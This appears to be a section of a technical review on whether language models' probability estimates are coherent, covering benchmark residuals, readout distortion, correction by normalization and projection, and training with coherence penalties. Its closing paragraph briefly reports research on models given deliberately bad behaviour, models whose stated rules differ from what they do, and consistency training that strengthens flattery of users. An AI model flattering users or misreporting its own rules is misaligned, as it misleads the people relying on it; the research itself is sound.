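In one of Potash's items, X is the closure of an invented textile plant by the end of the year. The prompt says that 30 percent of such claims are true and that 65 percent of news sources are careful. Careful sources are right in 85 percent of their reports, and careless ones in 55 percent. Three sources have reported on the plant, and the prompt gives their track records. One of them, the *Vigoum Gazette*, reports that the plant won't close. The hidden state is whether the *Gazette* is careful, and the true probabilities are:

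| State | Probability of the state | Probability of closure in that state |
|---|---|---|
| The *Gazette* is careful | 0.258 | 0.114 |
| The *Gazette* is careless | 0.742 | 0.374 |

Closure is less likely if the *Gazette* is careful, because its report then deserves more weight. The total probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

A model answers five questions about this item in separate conversations, one directly about closure and one for each number in the table. Potash uses the formula to combine the last four answers and compares the result with the direct answer. The residual is the difference between the two in log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. If a model got the four parts right but answered 0.40 to the direct question, its log-odds would be −0.41 instead of −0.81, a residual of about 0.41. Near a probability of one half, a residual of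 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Other items concern the cause of a pump's fault, or claims with several parts and unreliable reports about each. Some items state every number, and others use only words such as "usually". Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts. The average residuals come from 90 items, while the estimates of persistent incoherence come from a subset with repeated wordings:

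| Model | Average residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
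| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

On the probability scale, the average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Nearly all the incoherence arose on the harder items. When a synthetic item stated every number, so the answer was a routine calculation, the average residual was at most 0.055 for every model. On the claims with several parts and only verbal evidence, the average reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

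### Noise that averages out and incoherence that stays

Potash separated noise from lasting incoherence by asking some items in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If the three residuals are 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, they average to zero, and the model is only unstable. If they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, they average 0.3, and the inconsistency persists across wordings.

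The variation between wordings gives an estimate σ² of the noise variance. Averaging three wordings leaves a third of that variance, so Potash squares each item's average residual, averages the squares over items, subtracts σ²/3, and takes the square root. The result is the persistent residual in the table.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average residual and similar noise, but Gemini's persistent residual is more than twice as large. Repeating the questions would therefore remove more of GLM's incoherence than of Gemini's, although the two intervals overlap. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exactly coherent on most items and far off on a few. Its persistent residual exceeds its average residual because squaring gives those few items more weight.

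For most models, the lasting errors differed in direction from item to item. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers were higher on average than the combined ones, and Gemini's were lower, but these average differences were small compared with the variation between items. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount would therefore remove little of the error.

### Larger residuals, larger errors

Within each model, items with larger residuals tended to have larger errors in the direct answer. The rank correlations ranged from 0.40 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on items with residuals above 0.5 as on items with residuals of at most 0.1, though GPT-6.1 Sol had only two items above 0.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 only four.

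Potash points out that part of this relation is arithmetic. The residual can't exceed the error of the direct answer plus the error of the combined one, so if it is large, at least one of those answers must be far from the truth. If the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, that alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37, which is within the 95 percent intervals for four of the seven models. The link therefore doesn't require a deeper connection between coherence and accuracy. It is still useful because a user can calculate the residual without knowing the truth.

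A large residual doesn't show which answer to replace. When the residual was above 0.5, Gemini's combined answer was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64 percent of the time, while Claude Haiku 5.5's was closer only 28 percent of the time. For every model, the combined answer was closer in fewer than half of all cases.

In one item, the location of the error is clear. The prompt gave records of 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a random battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever line it came from. Of the batteries that had been charged slowly, 67.35 percent kept their capacity. But technicians had used slow charging mostly on the older line, whose slowly charged batteries lasted better. Weighting the two lines by their shares of all 300 batteries gives the correct answer:

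0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605.

DeepSeek V4-Pro gave every number on the left correctly when asked for each one separately, but it answered 0.6735 to the direct question. It had calculated the rate among slowly charged batteries instead of the effect of charging all the batteries slowly.

A small residual does not guarantee accuracy. Even when the two routes differed by at most 0.1, the direct answer had an average error of 0.21 to 0.41, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near one half. Some of this error depends on the numbers a model assigns to words such as "usually", which have no exact meaning.

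### Passing the simple test

All seven models did well on the sum rule itself. Across all checks on an event and its complement or on a full set of hidden states, each model's median distance from a sum of one was between 0 and 0.02. But many of them were incoherent when they had to reason through a hidden state, so a model whose probabilities for the states sum to one doesn't necessarily combine those probabilities correctly.

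The medians give little information about the worst cases. Rescaling the probabilities of the hidden states to sum to one reduced Claude Opus 5.5's average residual from 0.115 to 0.085, so some of its sums must have been noticeably different from one. But for every model, roughly three quarters or more of the average residual remained after rescaling.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably make answers more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least before answering, but they differ from the others in many ways. Comparing one model's answers to the three wordings of the same item keeps the model and the difficulty fixed. In these comparisons, residuals were neither reliably larger nor smaller when the model reasoned for longer, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. This doesn't establish the effect of deliberately changing the amount of reasoning, because Potash ran each model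 at only one setting, which was low for Grok 4.7, high for DeepSeek and GLM, and medium for the others.

### Better calibration with the violations left in place

Improving a model's calibration may leave its coherence unchanged. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured both properties in a workshop paper, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*.

The main experiment used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and 1,500 factual questions. The model answered each question 16 times and, in response to a separate prompt, estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. On average, the sum of its confidences in the different answers to a question exceeded one by about 5. The model was almost certain of each answer, even though the answers contradicted one another.

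Matta and colleagues also measured confidence by the share of the 16 replies that gave the same answer. These shares always sum to one, so the researchers tested them on two-step questions, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. In 31 percent of cases, the model was more confident about the whole question than about the second step alone when given the correct answer to the first. They count this as incoherent because the whole question is harder.

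That inference doesn't always hold. A model may misidentify the film's director and give a 90 percent probability that this person was born in Paris. When asked about the real director, it may give only a 60 percent probability for Lyon. These probabilities are coherent because they concern different people, so the 31 percent figure probably includes some factual mistakes.

The paper claims that common ways of improving calibration leave such violations unchanged, but its results are mixed. Additional training on human feedback reduced one Llama model's calibration error from 0.365 to 0.325 but made its confidence in two-step questions 15 percent less consistent with its confidence in the parts. Asking a smaller Llama model to think step by step reduced the calibration error by 22 percent and the inconsistency by 41 percent. These comparisons used at most 200 questions per task.

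Yuan and colleagues give clearer evidence that recalibration can fail to restore coherence. They applied Platt scaling, a standard method that fits one curve to past results and uses it to adjust every forecast. This increased violations of the sum rule by 28 percent and made the forecasts slightly less accurate.

### Incoherent beliefs or a distorting readout

Some violations remain after averaging has removed the noise, and they have two possible explanations. The model may work out a new estimate for each question, so that no single set of probabilities lies behind its answers. Or it may have coherent probabilities that the readout distorts.

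According to Matta and colleagues, a violation shows that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the readout doesn't represent them faithfully, or both, but it doesn't show which. To find out, they propose rewording the question. If the readout gives the same probability for every wording and the violations persist, they attribute the incoherence to the model's beliefs.

Checking that a readout gives the same result for every wording isn't sufficient, because a readout that added 0.05 to every probability would pass and still make coherent beliefs look incoherent. The readouts in the paper's experiment didn't clearly pass this test either. The confidences taken from repeated replies changed by 0.163 on average when the question was reworded. The other readouts changed less, but mainly because they were close to certainty almost every time. The results therefore don't justify the paper's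 conclusion that the incoherence belongs to the model itself.

The best evidence that a readout can distort a model's beliefs comes from Li and colleagues. They found that Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for an event and its complement summed to less than one with one readout and more than one with the other. If the model had coherent beliefs behind both sets of answers, the two readouts must have distorted them in opposite directions.

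Other results fit better with the idea that the model makes a new estimate each time. An irrelevant remark about a phone battery made GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts less coherent. DeepSeek V4-Pro's wrong answer about the charged batteries, 0.6735, is the exact answer to a different question, so it can't be a simple distortion of the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B's near-perfect coherence when it saw all 14 events together fits both interpretations, because the model could have reported probabilities it already had or made up a consistent set on the spot.

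The distortion account is also hard to refute unless its defenders limit what a readout can do, because a distortion that may differ for every question can explain any set of answers. In a stricter version, one fixed curve turns each underlying probability into an answer, so questions about the same event get the same answer. Jev and Qwen gave different average answers to "not X" and "Y or Z", which describe the same event, so the stricter version fails for them. A distortion that also depends on the wording remains possible.

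Matta and colleagues argue that, with either fault, someone who has to act on the model's answers can't treat them as coherent probabilities. But which fault it is matters to anyone looking for a better readout. A different way of asking might recover coherent probabilities if the model has them, but not if it makes a new estimate for each question, because then there is no single set to recover.

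## Correcting incoherent probabilities and training against them

Software can correct a model's incoherent probabilities without querying the model again. If the answers for Adams, Baker and Clark are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, any correction must remove the excess of 0.2, but there are many ways to divide it among the three. A developer can also try to prevent the excess by training the model to answer coherently.

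### Dividing by the sum or subtracting the excess

Normalization divides each probability by the total. Euclidean projection replaces the forecast with the nearest coherent one, which here means subtracting a third of the excess from each answer:

| | Adams | Baker | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Normalized | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| Projected | 0.433 | 0.333 | 0.233 |

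Normalization preserves the ratios between the probabilities, so Adams stays 5/3 times as likely to win as Clark, while projection preserves the differences, so Adams's probability stays 0.2 higher than Clark's.

Subtracting equal amounts can push a small probability below zero. The forecast (0.9, 0.3, 0.02) sums to 1.22, and subtracting a third of the excess from each number would give Clark −0.053. Raising only that number to zero would leave a total of 1.053. The projection must therefore be restricted to non-negative numbers. We set Clark to zero, which leaves an excess of 0.2, and subtract 0.1 each from Adams and Baker to get (0.8, 0.2, 0). With more outcomes, we repeat the step until no number is negative.

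Normalization gives (0.738, 0.246, 0.016) instead. The Brier penalties, added over the three candidates, are:

| Winner | Original | Normalized | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.080 |
| Baker | 1.300 | 1.113 | 1.280 |
| Clark | 1.860 | 1.572 | 1.680 |

The dominance theorem guarantees that projection lowers the penalty whoever wins, and in this example the penalty falls by at least 0.02. Normalization lowers the penalty more than projection does if Baker or Clark wins, but raises it if Adams wins.

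Normalization also has a guarantee, but for a different proper score, which penalizes a probability x by x − 1 − ln x if the outcome happens and by x if it doesn't. If the probabilities in a partition sum to S, normalizing them lowers the total penalty by S − 1 − ln S, whichever outcome happens. For a sum of 1.2, the reduction is 0.018. This guarantee does not extend to the Brier score.

Projection can also turn a 2 percent chance into zero, as it did for Clark. If Clark then wins, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. Giving every outcome at least 1 percent avoids this, but it weakens the Brier guarantee because it worsens forecasts that correctly gave a losing candidate zero.

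Neither method can identify which answer was wrong. If Clark's probability should be 0.1 instead of 0.3 and the other two are correct, projection lowers Clark's only to 0.233 and makes the other two wrong. The forecast as a whole gets closer to the true probabilities, but a user interested only in Adams gets a less accurate number.

The guarantees also require a complete list of outcomes. If a model gives the three candidates 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 and a fourth candidate wins, projection raises the Brier penalty on the three listed candidates from 0.26 to 0.38.

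The choice of correction method can matter. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, asked Google's Gemma 2 9B for the probabilities of 1,728 dice events and their complements. Each pair's sum differed from one by 0.130 on average. Normalization removed nearly all of this error, but the mean squared difference from the true probabilities rose slightly, from 0.060 to 0.065.

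Projection would have reduced that error. If a pair's sum differs from one by d, projection lowers the average squared error of its two answers by exactly d²/4, because the true probabilities sum to one. The average deviation was 0.130, so projection would have lowered the mean squared error by at least 0.004, to 0.056 or less. Normalization may have done worse because it magnifies small answers. It turns 0.1 and 0.01 into 0.91 and 0.09, while projection gives 0.545 and 0.455.

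Despite the Brier guarantee, projection can reduce the number of questions a model gets right. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, applied projection to 206 pairs of answers from a small Qwen model. Accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 percent on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 percent on pairs that worded the same claim in two ways. For example, a model might give a true claim a probability of 0.6 in one wording and 0.3 in another. Projection changes both answers to 0.45, which lowers the total squared error from 0.65 to 0.605 but leaves both answers below 0.5, so the model gets both wrong instead of one.

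### Correcting an answer with a related question

A user who asks one question may have no other answers to compare it with. Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster that generates the missing comparison. When a user asks whether Adams will win, the program:

1. writes a related question, such as whether Adams will not win,
2. asks the underlying model both questions separately,
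3. calculates the prices that give a trader the largest guaranteed profit in the logarithmic market described earlier, and
4. returns the trader's price for the original question.

For the earlier pair of 0.5 and 0.7, the trader's prices were 0.396 and 0.604, so the program returns 0.396.

The program's answers can still be incoherent. If the user asks whether Adams will not win, the program writes a new negation of that question, and the model might not assign it 0.5. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program then returns about 0.55 for the original question and 0.65 for the first paraphrase.

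To shrink these remaining differences, the program can apply the procedure again to its corrected answers. With complements, each round doubles the number of answers needed, so four rounds take 16. Because repeated rounds need so many answers, Paleka and colleagues tested only a few versions, all based on GPT-4o mini. They corrected against complements, paraphrases, both, or a form of the law of total probability, with up to four rounds.

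Each correction made the forecaster more coherent on the relation it used. Coherence improved most for complements, less for paraphrases, and least for the law of total probability. Correcting for complements and paraphrases together improved coherence on both. However, the researchers saw no reliable improvement in forecasting accuracy or in coherence on other relations.

The lack of a gain in accuracy doesn't contradict the dominance theorem. The theorem guarantees a lower total penalty for all the corrected answers together, but ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of them. In the example, the squared errors if Adams wins are:

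| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Will Adams win? | 0.250 | 0.365 |
| Will Adams not win? | 0.490 | 0.365 |
| Total | 0.740 | 0.730 |

The total error falls, but the error on the question the user asked rises. Over many questions, the correction helps only if the answers to the related questions add useful information. If the model is less accurate on negated questions, mixing in those answers could cancel the benefit. Any gain could also be too small to detect, since correcting even a sum of 1.2 guarantees an improvement of only about 0.01 per answer.

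Correcting one relation can also break another. A model that gives Adams 0.5, Baker 0.4 and "Adams or Baker" 0.9 satisfies the rule for unions. If the program lowers Adams to 0.396 to resolve a conflict with "Adams does not win", the two candidates' probabilities sum to 0.796, while "Adams or Baker" stays at 0.9. Correcting all these probabilities together would avoid the problem, but someone first has to list the questions and their logical relations.

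### When each outcome goes to a different model

That list may be missing when an application divides a question among several models. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, a May 2026 preprint by Anany Kotawala, examines such systems. One question was which sector the largest US stock market launch by an AI startup in 2026 would come from. Four models each estimated the probability of one sector (infrastructure, model laboratories, applications or other) without knowing about the other three. Their answers summed to 2.50.

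Kotawala proves that individually coherent models always give jointly coherent probabilities if and only if the logical rules place no constraints between questions that go to different models. Suppose one model estimates the probabilities of rain and no rain, while another estimates the probabilities that Adams wins and that Adams doesn't win. Any coherent pair of estimates from the first model is consistent with any coherent pair from the second.

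If three models separately estimate the chances of Adams, Baker and Clark, each answer is coherent on its own, but most combinations of answers don't sum to one. The possible combinations fill a cube, and the coherent ones form only a triangle inside it. The theorem doesn't show how far real answers will be from that triangle.

Averaging avoids the problem because if every model gives a coherent forecast for all three candidates, the average is coherent too. But with four models, this takes four times as many answers, so applications often divide the questions among the models instead.

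To measure the problem, Kotawala used four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each model answered every question eight times, and Kotawala projected its average answers onto the coherent set. For each question in a set, he then randomly chose one model and kept only its answer. Any remaining incoherence therefore came from combining answers from different models. There were 1,876 combinations, covering four kinds of logical relation:

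| Relation | Combinations | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | 268 | 94% |
| Event and complement | 536 | 66% |
| A, B, and "A or B" | 536 | 43% |
| A, B, and "A and B" | 536 | 33% |

These percentages include very small violations. About half of the 1,770 combinations with known results were within 0.004 of the nearest coherent forecast. For partitions, the mean distance was 0.118, which for four outcomes corresponds to a sum that differed from one by about 0.24. With stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the mean distance fell to 0.072, but 97.8 percent of the partitions were still at least slightly incoherent. Using four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of four different models gave a mean distance of 0.058, so disagreement between models explains only part of the incoherence.

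Kotawala compared three remedies that use language models with projection:

| Remedy | Partitions | Mean distance before | Mean distance after | Still above 0.05 | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give each model web search results | 30 | 0.260 | 0.283 | 87% | 20 |
| Describe the partition in the prompt | 30 | 0.260 | 0.066 | 53% | 5 |
| Ask another model to combine the answers | 100 | 0.214 | 0.028 | 15% | 7 |
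| Projection | 100 | 0.214 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Web search made the average worse. Its 20 cases may include some that stayed the same. The other two remedies reduced the average considerably but left many violations and made some forecasts less coherent. Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison favors projection, because the software was given the logical relations while the language models had to infer them from text.

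In another test on 20 partitions, the models received the full list of outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must sum to one, and each other's earlier answers. The mean distance fell only from 0.519 to 0.298. Overcorrection may be one reason. If the models for Adams, Baker and Clark have answered 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, each can bring the total to one by lowering its own answer by 0.2. If all three do so at once, the total falls from 1.2 to 0.6.

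A planning model that could query the others repeatedly did better. When the planner was a frontier reasoning model, none of 200 forecasts remained incoherent, but this required about 6.7 calls per outcome. Projection needs only one call per outcome and about a millisecond of calculation.

Projection also made most of the combined forecasts more accurate. The Brier score improved by 0.014 for complement pairs, 0.008 for "and" questions and 0.005 for partitions, but worsened by 0.003 for "or" questions. Projection can't worsen the score if the results obey the assumed relation, so some of the recorded "or" results must have violated it, which is also Kotawala's explanation. The reported overall improvement of 0.018 is larger than any of the separate figures, so Kotawala must have calculated it differently.

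Kotawala also calculated the payoff from dividing a stake among the outcomes in proportion to the forecast. For a partition, betting in proportion to the uncorrected answers is the same as normalizing them first, so this test compares normalization with projection. On 162 partition bets, projection raised the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.60, with a 95 percent interval from 0.15 to 1.15. With the stronger models, the gain was 0.107, and the interval included zero. A few bets can dominate these averages, because giving a very low probability to the outcome that occurs sharply lowers the logarithm of the payoff.

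Most of these experiments assigned questions to models at random, so violation rates may differ in real applications. When a planning model chose which model answered each question, the mean distance on 20 partitions was 0.113, compared with 0.231 under random assignment, but all 20 were still incoherent.

### Recovering probabilities from inside the model

Projection changes only the model's answers. If a model has coherent probabilities that its answers distort, they might be recoverable from its internal calculations. Zhu and colleagues tried this with the dice questions, using embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text internally. For each question, they took the last token's embedding from the model's final layer.

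Zhu and colleagues then trained a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The first network compresses each embedding into a short list of numbers, and the second rebuilds the embedding from that list. They also required the second network to produce the embedding of the complementary question when the sign of the first number in the list is reversed. For example, reversing the sign should turn the embedding for "rolling a 5" into the one for "rolling a number other than 5".

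They chose a change of sign because the log-odds of an event and its complement differ only in sign. If the first number is z, the recovered probability is

e^z / (1 + e^z).

A value of 0.8 gives 0.69 and −0.8 gives 0.31, which sum to one. In practice, the network compresses the two questions separately and may produce 0.8 for one and −0.7 for the other, so the sum can still be slightly off.

On 480 new dice questions, the results for Gemma were:

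| Method | Average distance of a pair's sum from one | Mean squared error | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 0.137 | 0.093 | 0.73 |
| Stated, then normalized | 0.002 | 0.101 | 0.71 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.101 | 0.73 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. The coherence came from the sign-reversal task, since the average deviation was 0.346 without it. A simpler method, trained on the true probabilities, was almost perfect on its training questions but failed on new ones.

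The method didn't use the true probabilities, so a correlation of 0.73 indicates that the embeddings contain information about them. The correlation doesn't show that the model has coherent beliefs, because the researchers designed the training to find a number that changes sign between an event and its complement. The experiments covered only dice and complement pairs, so they don't show whether the method would make three candidates' probabilities sum to one. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies with closed models usually don't provide.

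### Making coherence part of training

Dragonevskiy proves for a simple case that ordinary training can produce incoherent answers. Suppose half of the training texts come from a writer who claims that Adams will win, and half from a writer who claims the opposite. The first writer uses a formal style 80 percent of the time, and the second 20 percent. The best possible prediction of the next words then gives "Adams will win" a probability of 0.8 after a formal prompt, and "Adams will not win" a probability of 0.8 after an informal one.

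A user who asks about a win formally and a loss informally therefore gets probabilities that sum to 1.6. More data would not fix this, because these probabilities are already the best predictions of the text. Although a text's style is evidence about who wrote it, a user's choice of style is not evidence about the election.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many such failures arise because training scores each answer separately. They propose scoring related answers together, using a function that measures their consistency. For the election, this function could be minus the absolute sum deviation. Training could then require full consistency, penalize inconsistency, or move the model toward the nearest consistent set of answers. The argument is general and also covers problems such as flattery of users, but the paper contains no experiments.

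Andrews makes a more specific but also untested proposal in *Revealed Rationality*: use the arbitrage profit as the penalty. Calculating the profit doesn't require known outcomes, so training could use unlimited invented questions and questions about the distant future. Andrews also suggests varying the wording and having a second model search for questions that the first answers incoherently.

Like projection, this penalty can't identify the wrong answer. For the forecast (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), the profit is a third of the excess, so lowering any answer by 0.01 reduces the penalty by the same amount. The model's other training has to determine which answer should change.

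Some evidence suggests that training on results alone can help. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts but not for consistency. The model's violations on the consistency tests by Paleka and colleagues still fell.

### Coherent but uninformative answers

A model rewarded only for coherence could answer 0.5 to every yes/no question. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a forecaster passes their tests on complements, paraphrases and the law of total probability. Training on three-way partitions as well would rule this out, but a model could then give each outcome 1/3 or put all its confidence in an arbitrary one. Adding more tests makes such shortcuts harder to find, but no test of coherence can exclude them all.

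Andrews therefore recommends the penalty only as an addition to other training, and Pres and colleagues give similar advice. Dragonevskiy tested the risk on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, training one group of models only on factual yes/no questions and giving another group the same training plus a penalty for incoherence. The penalty covered incoherence between a claim and its negation, and between Russian and English versions of the same question.

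Two of the four models trained with the penalty became coherent but less accurate. Dragonevskiy describes two forms of this failure, answering 0.5 to everything and giving extreme answers that were consistent with each other but had little relation to the truth. This happened even though the models were also learning facts.

A follow-up experiment added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known. The average results were:

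| Training | Models | Median distance of a pair's sum from one | Correct on new facts | Correct on chains of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.47 | 55% | 72–73% |
| Facts only, first experiment | 4 | 0.66 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and coherence | 4 | 0.006 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts only, follow-up | 10 | 0.56 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts, coherence and Brier penalty | 10 | 0.003 | 85% | 91% |

Training on facts alone made the answers less coherent, although the models got many more facts right. Training with all three parts made the answers almost perfectly coherent with little or no loss of accuracy, and 8 of the 10 models met the preregistered standard for stability. The follow-up also gave the coherence penalty less weight and kept the best intermediate version of each model. The lower weight wasn't essential, because four models with the original weight also did well. Keeping the best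 intermediate versions may have contributed to the improvement.

In a separate test without the coherence penalty, the Brier penalty reduced the median deviation for complement pairs from 0.56 to 0.24, because it trained the model on the correct answers to both a claim and its negation. Only the coherence penalty reduced the differences between the Russian and English versions.

The training also improved coherence on a relation it hadn't included. If A is older than B and B is older than C, then A is older than C, and the trained models violated this less often than the original model. ArbitrageForecaster showed no such transfer, but it only corrects answers and leaves the model unchanged. The result is limited to short questions built from templates, and none of Dragonevskiy's tests used a partition of three or more outcomes.

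Dragonevskiy also tried the adversary that Andrews and Paleka and colleagues had suggested. A small network chose which sets of answers to bet against, with no information about which sets were logically related. It learned to place 75 percent of its bets on the related sets, up from about half, and training against it made the answers about as coherent as the exact calculation had. The network chose from ready-made sets, so the experiment doesn't show that an adversary could write good questions itself.

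The method was less stable on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Complement pairs became coherent, but one of four trained models fell to 51 percent accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. The untrained model also shows that coherence can be uninformative. It had almost no measured incoherence on most types of question, but it was nearly certain of almost every answer, which makes consistency easy.

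Training for consistency can also change the wrong side of a conflict. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method for making a model's account of its own rules match its behavior. If a model claims that it refuses certain requests but then complies, the training can change either the behavior or the stated rule. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, UK AI Security Institute) reports tests of seven consistency methods on 108 models that had deliberately been given bad behavior. The effects differed significantly between cases, and Pres and colleagues cite the work as evidence that consistency training can strengthen a model's tendency to flatter users.
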